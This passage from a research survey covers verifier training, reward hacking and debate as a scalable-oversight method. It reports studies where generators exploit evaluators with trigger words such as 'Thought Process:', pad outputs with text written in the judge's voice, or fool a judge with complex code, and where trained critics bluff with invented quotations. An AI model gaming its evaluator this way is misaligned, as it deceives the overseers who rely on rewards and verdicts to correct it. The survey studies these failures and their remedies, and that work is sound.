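Here γ is the share of problems the generator can work on, ε_s depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong steps while it learns, and ε_c on how often it rejects correct ones. If γ is 0.9, ε_c is 0.05, and ε_s and δ are each 0.01, at most 1% of problems end in a wrong solution and at most 17% in "I don't know".

The theorem makes strong assumptions:

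- From every correct partial solution it reaches on those problems, the generator has at least some fixed chance α of writing a correct next step. A correct step must also make progress, so dead ends don't count.
- The set of verifiers from which the system learns includes a perfect one.
- An expert is available during training to say where a solution first goes wrong.
- New problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, and the generator itself doesn't change.

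A team of generators can satisfy the first assumption together, as long as at least one of them can write each next step. This is a better theoretical reason to mix specialists than voting provides, because no member has to be able to solve the whole problem.

As with filtering whole answers, accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one. In the ten-step example, a verifier that rejects half of the correct steps only doubles the average number of tries per step, from two to four. If the verifier instead accepts a tenth of the wrong steps, about 9% of accepted steps are wrong, and only 39% of finished solutions are entirely correct.

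But a verifier that never accepts a wrong step can take far longer to learn. Suppose there are 1,024 possible sets of rules for judging steps, and only one is correct. A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining sets makes at most 10 mistakes, since each mistake rules out at least half of them. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that even one remaining set rejects, so it can make up to 1,023 mistakes.

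Balcan and colleagues also prove that the verifier may need to train on the results of its own decisions. If it trains only on sessions with a perfect verifier, its training data don't include what the generator does after a mistaken rejection. In their worst case, the generator responds to such a rejection with an unfamiliar wrong step, which the verifier may accept.

### Training a generator and verifier in turn

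DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a large practical example. A proof can reach the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, so an answer key isn't enough to grade it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts mark proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its mark. The verifier's reward for its predicted mark was 1 − |predicted mark − expert's mark|.

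A verifier could earn this reward by giving a faulty proof the right mark and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for the mark by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of marking accuracy, although the meta-verifier itself gave these scores.

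The generator writes a proof and an assessment of it. If both have the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof's mark) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

where the second term depends on both the accuracy of the generator's own mark and the reality of the flaws it lists. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator identifies its flaws, and nothing if the generator calls it perfect. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

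Each cycle trains the verifier first, then trains the generator from it. The next verifier starts from a model that combines proof checking and proof writing. The new generator writes proofs whose flaws are harder to find, and these become training data for the next verifier. To mark these proofs, the system runs the verifier on each one many times and uses the meta-verifier to check its objections. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the assessments that gave the lowest mark, the proof receives that mark. If it confirms no objections, the proof receives 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped from the dataset. In the last two cycles, this procedure completely replaced human marking.

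In the final system, one model both writes and checks proofs. For each contest problem, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own checks. However, Shao and colleagues don't compare the system with debate or with other uses of the same computation, so we can't tell how much the verifier contributed.

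Repeated checking also can't catch a flaw that the model never recognizes, though it works well for flaws the model recognizes occasionally. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent checks all miss it in only about one in 850 proofs.

Smaller experiments suggest that a verifier should keep learning as its generator changes. In *V1* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs and to compare them. It did better on every benchmark when trained on its current programs than on programs written before training began. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks.

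Yet a frozen verifier worked well in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), where a generator learned to revise its answers using the verifier's comments. Accuracy after revision rose by 33% in relative terms, and even the first attempts, written before any comments, improved by about 30%. The frozen verifier probably worked because it only gave advice. The reward came from known correct answers, so the generator gained nothing by fooling the verifier.

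### When the generator learns to fool its evaluator

If the evaluator supplies the reward, the generator may learn to exploit the evaluator's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. How often the evaluator makes errors matters less than whether the generator can learn to cause them.

Suppose an evaluator makes random errors, giving a reward of 1 to 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Correct answers still earn more on average, so training favors them, but the average difference in reward is only 0.5 instead of 1. In general, this difference is TPR + TNR − 1, and training helps when it is positive, which is also the condition for filtering to help. But if some phrase makes the evaluator accept any answer, an answer with that phrase always earns 1, while a correct answer without it earns 0.8 on average.

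The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed mostly fit this account. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the evaluator accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct evaluator. Phrases that sound like the start of an argument easily swayed one language-model judge. After the generator was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

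Hacking can be less obvious when the evaluator marks an answer against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on medical and science questions with either a weak evaluator, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the evaluator had newly marked as met and measured how many of them all three checkers judged unmet.

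| Newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evaluator, early → late in training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong evaluator, range over training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

One common error was giving full credit when an answer met only one of two required conditions. Part of the rise with the weak evaluator may be statistical, because once the generator has made the easy improvements, mistakes make up a larger share of any new credit it receives. But the answers did get worse on a separate medical benchmark, where the generator trained with the weak evaluator peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong evaluator was still improving at the end.

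### How well do the remedies work?

A stronger evaluator is the simplest remedy. In this experiment, it wrongly gave credit about one-seventh as many times, but it didn't eliminate the errors. An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test is also only a rough guide to how it will perform in training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared two corrections to a verifier that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. The paper found more hacking when the same exploit worked on many different questions, so the errors that allow such exploits are probably the ones to fix first.

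A developer can also close a loophole after finding it. During training with the evaluator from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code until the judge model accepted them by mistake. Adding a general style check stopped this.

Training the judge on known tricks is a more systematic version. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which this training reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other tricks, which fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

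Occasional access to a perfect evaluator only partly protects against hacking. In the experiments with trigger words, using one at every tenth step was enough to keep mild hacking from permanently limiting accuracy. Preventing a complete collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the trigger word.

Another option is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the generator write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. This likelihood rises as the generator learns what the criteria require, and measuring it requires no outside judge. In all four training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the three checkers. With the weak evaluator, the reward did not show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to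 it.

If one model both generates and evaluates answers, it can also raise its reward by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this by training the model's judgements on labelled examples, which weren't enough on their own, and by penalizing it for accepting answers that fail.

A better evaluator can't correct a bad list of criteria. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, even with the stronger evaluator, judges that used the list preferred the trained generator, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the criteria mostly rewarded including information.

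## Can a debate serve as the evaluator?

Debate can take the evaluator's place in a generator-evaluator system, because a judge that overlooks a flaw in an answer may see it once another model points it out. A generator writes an answer, models argue about whether it is right, and a judge decides. The aim is a better verdict, whereas most of the debates described so far aimed at a better answer. If a generator is right on 40% of questions, perfect verdicts still leave it wrong on the other 60%. But a user can then tell which answers to discard, and the verdicts can serve as an accurate reward in training.

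### Panels of judges

The simplest debate evaluator is a panel of judges that talk before they vote. ChatEval (Chan and colleagues, 2023) used debate among several models to assess the quality of texts. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used seven copies of one model, which debate a judgement with one another, such as which of two answers is better. The panel stops if all seven agree, and otherwise votes after at most ten rounds.

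The table compares these panels with a plain vote of seven judges. The averages are calculated from the published scores on six benchmarks (four for Llama).

| Judge model | Average change with debate, points | Worst and best benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.1 | +0.8 and +4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.0 | 0.0 and +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.0 | −4.4 and +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.5 | −7.8 and +2.3 |

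Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate raised scores by an average of 0.3 points but used at least several times as many generations. Gemini, the strongest of the four models, improved on every benchmark. This fits the earlier sign that debate works better for stronger models, but most of the individual differences could be due to chance.

Hu, Tan and colleagues also prove that debate beats a vote, assuming that at least one judge starts with the right view of the question and that the judges' responses are independent once that view is fixed. Judges that read one another's responses are unlikely to stay independent. On one benchmark, most panels had become unanimous by the second round, with their judges either all right or all wrong.

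To save computation, they add a stopping rule. After each round, a program counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question and fits a distribution of judge accuracy to the counts. It then measures the largest gap between this round's cumulative distribution and the last one's:

D_t = max_x |F_t(x) − F_{t−1}(x)|

The debate ends when D_t stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Debates ended after two to eight rounds, and stopping then lowered accuracy by at most about one point. But counting the judges that are right requires the answer key, so a developer could use the rule to choose a number of rounds on questions with known answers, but not to decide when a panel should stop on a new question.

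### One advocate or two

Most research on debate as an evaluator has a different aim, scalable oversight, which means finding ways for a person or a weaker model to supervise a model that knows more. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. In their proposal, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. The researchers hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy for both models, because an opponent can expose a lie.

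Experiments usually compare debate with a judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer.

In the standard form of consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer is right on only 50% of questions. If the consultant instead chose its own answer and was right 84% of the time, the same judge would score 84%. Assigned consultancy is therefore a fairly weak baseline for debate, and comparing debate with the judge alone is more informative.

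### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. The debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the system generated 16 arguments and used the one that a model rated most persuasive.

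| Accuracy, % | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Without the story or a debate, the model judge did no better than guessing, and debate closed more than half of that gap. The human figures come from 21 people and 47 questions.

Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In debate, selection helped the side arguing for the right answer more, probably because the story contained better evidence for it. In consultancy, selection made consultants arguing for the wrong answer better at misleading the judge, and no opponent was there to rebut them.

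Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases that the human judges got wrong. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant that avoided it. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Letting the human judges ask questions during the debate didn't raise their accuracy.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from the quotations. A model judge that saw only the quotations was more accurate than one that also saw the arguments, because free text gave the wrong side more room to mislead. Accuracy was lower with arguments alone. As Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater whose quotations nobody can check could invent a story in which its answer is right. This matches the game theory discussed earlier, in which competition may fail to help when lying carries no penalty.

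### When nothing is hidden

A judge that hasn't read the text lacks information, while a supervisor of a more capable model may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models served as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. The table compares debate with the judge alone.

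| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

When the text was hidden from the judge, debate clearly helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the text worked better. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics, logic and science, debate helped only one of the four judges (p = 0.037), which is weak evidence when four were tested. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to use the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself and so had no stronger model to learn from.

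In 11 of 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, the judge's own faulty logic caused the mistake. Often the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

The same experiments also tested consultants that choose their own answer, which is closer to how people use models. Judges mostly agreed with these consultants, whether they were right or wrong. Adding an opponent helped judges catch many more wrong answers, but it also led them to reject more right ones. Average accuracy was no better than with the consultant alone, and often worse. Debate may still be more useful for training, because a judge that nearly always agrees with a model rewards its mistakes.

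### A critic that is free to agree

A model forced to attack an answer it believes can mislead the judge, as happened when Chen and colleagues used competitive debate to detect errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets both debaters hold their own views. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then speak for two rounds. A weaker judge sees the problem and the whole exchange, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

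They used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a judge that calls everything correct scores badly. F1 is like the earlier F2 score but gives precision and recall equal weight. The percentages in brackets show the share of problems each model solves alone.

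| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debate minus consultancy, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5 122B (74%) | Qwen3.5 35B (65%) | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Programs | gpt-oss 120B (68%) | gpt-oss 20B (59%) | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
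| Programs | Qwen3.5 35B (65%) | Qwen3 4B (52%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Debate helped three pairs a lot and two not at all. Where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Extra text from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. Adding a second independent consultant left the first pair's score roughly unchanged and lowered the last pair's by 5.6 points.

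Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. First, the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. In the last two pairs, the critic had essentially no advantage. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the critic instead. In the three successful pairs, judges checked in at least 91% of debates.

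The first condition is useful because a developer can measure it in advance, though it is close to common sense, since a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has little to add. A more obvious measure, how much better a model is at checking solutions than at writing them, didn't predict the result. The evidence is weak because there were only five pairs. If the critic's advantage were unrelated to the result, the three successful pairs would still have the three largest advantages one time in ten.

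Part of the gain also came from a weak baseline. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for a counterexample, and they made the 35B judge reject too many correct programs. Elasky and colleagues tried simpler instructions and a larger judge on the first pair's transcripts:

| Macro-F1, % | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
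|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B judge, original instructions | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| 35B judge, simpler instructions | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| 122B judge, original instructions | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| 122B judge, simpler instructions | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

With simpler instructions, the 35B judge's gain from debate over consultancy falls from about 14 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as the more reliable estimate. The later speeches added nothing, so one critique is enough and takes less compute.

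When a critic is used, the scores barely depend on which judge reads the debate. In all three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. Someone who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict directly. The judge matters when the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment doesn't test that case because the critic had no incentive to mislead.

Faulty answer keys can also distort these comparisons. On an earlier programming benchmark, debate seemed to raise the rate at which judges accepted wrong programs from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this increase to faults in the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten dates, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them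 wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

### Verdicts as rewards

Elasky and colleagues measured how accurate the verdicts would be as rewards, but they didn't train a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained on such verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A generator based on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic argued that its solution was wrong. The generator and critic were the same model under different prompts, and both learned during training. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. It solved about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the generator at the start, but the generator soon overtook it.

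The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six verdicts for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
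| Judge after one critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, which is the reward hacking described earlier. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks.

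The generator trained against the judge alone learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the generator didn't learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

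Slower learning may explain part of the difference. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and about half of each batch for the critic, which should slow the learning of both good and bad behavior. But in preliminary experiments, runs with a critic that didn't learn did no better than runs without a critic, so the critic's training seems to matter.

The critic also learned unwanted behaviour. Its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on defeating them, and by late training it rarely conceded. It often pointed out steps that were missing, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that a critic will learn to fool the judge unless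 something restrains it. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the generator improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

In a further test, the judge had to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator rebut the critic made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with one critique. Rebuttals added nothing when Elasky and colleagues tested finished models, so they may help mainly when training gives the critic a reason to exaggerate and the judge is too weak to notice.

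### Supervising a model that knows more than its judge

These results give some support to the 2018 proposal. A judge that solves only 13% of a set of puzzles can label solutions to them better with a critic's help, and a weak judge with a critic can train a stronger model without ruining it. Both results depend on a critic that finds mistakes the judge misses. The proposal uses the strong model to criticise itself, but a copy of the generator may miss the same mistakes the generator does.

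The judge must also be able to recognise a good criticism. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key in two ways. It learned well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge, and this problem may grow with the difference in ability between them. Subtle mistakes take longer to explain, but the word limits that keep the critic honest also restrict its explanations.

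The models in these experiments had mostly been trained to be honest already. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because correct solutions won more often. They acknowledge that this is a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive might be much harder to correct than one prompted to give wrong answers.

All the training results come from mathematics with known answers. Even there, the judge and the critic consider only the final answer, so a solution can win with faulty reasoning. In one trial debate on a proof-like problem, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic accept an unproved key step in a solution whose final answer was right. Nobody in these studies trained models on verdicts about research plans, essays or policy advice, where a judge often can't settle a dispute by checking a calculation or a quotation.

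The evidence is most relevant if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, because the gap in ability would then be similar to the one in these experiments. It is much weaker for people supervising a model far more capable than they are, because the human judges in 2024 chose between two answers about a short story, and any of them could have answered the question by reading the story.
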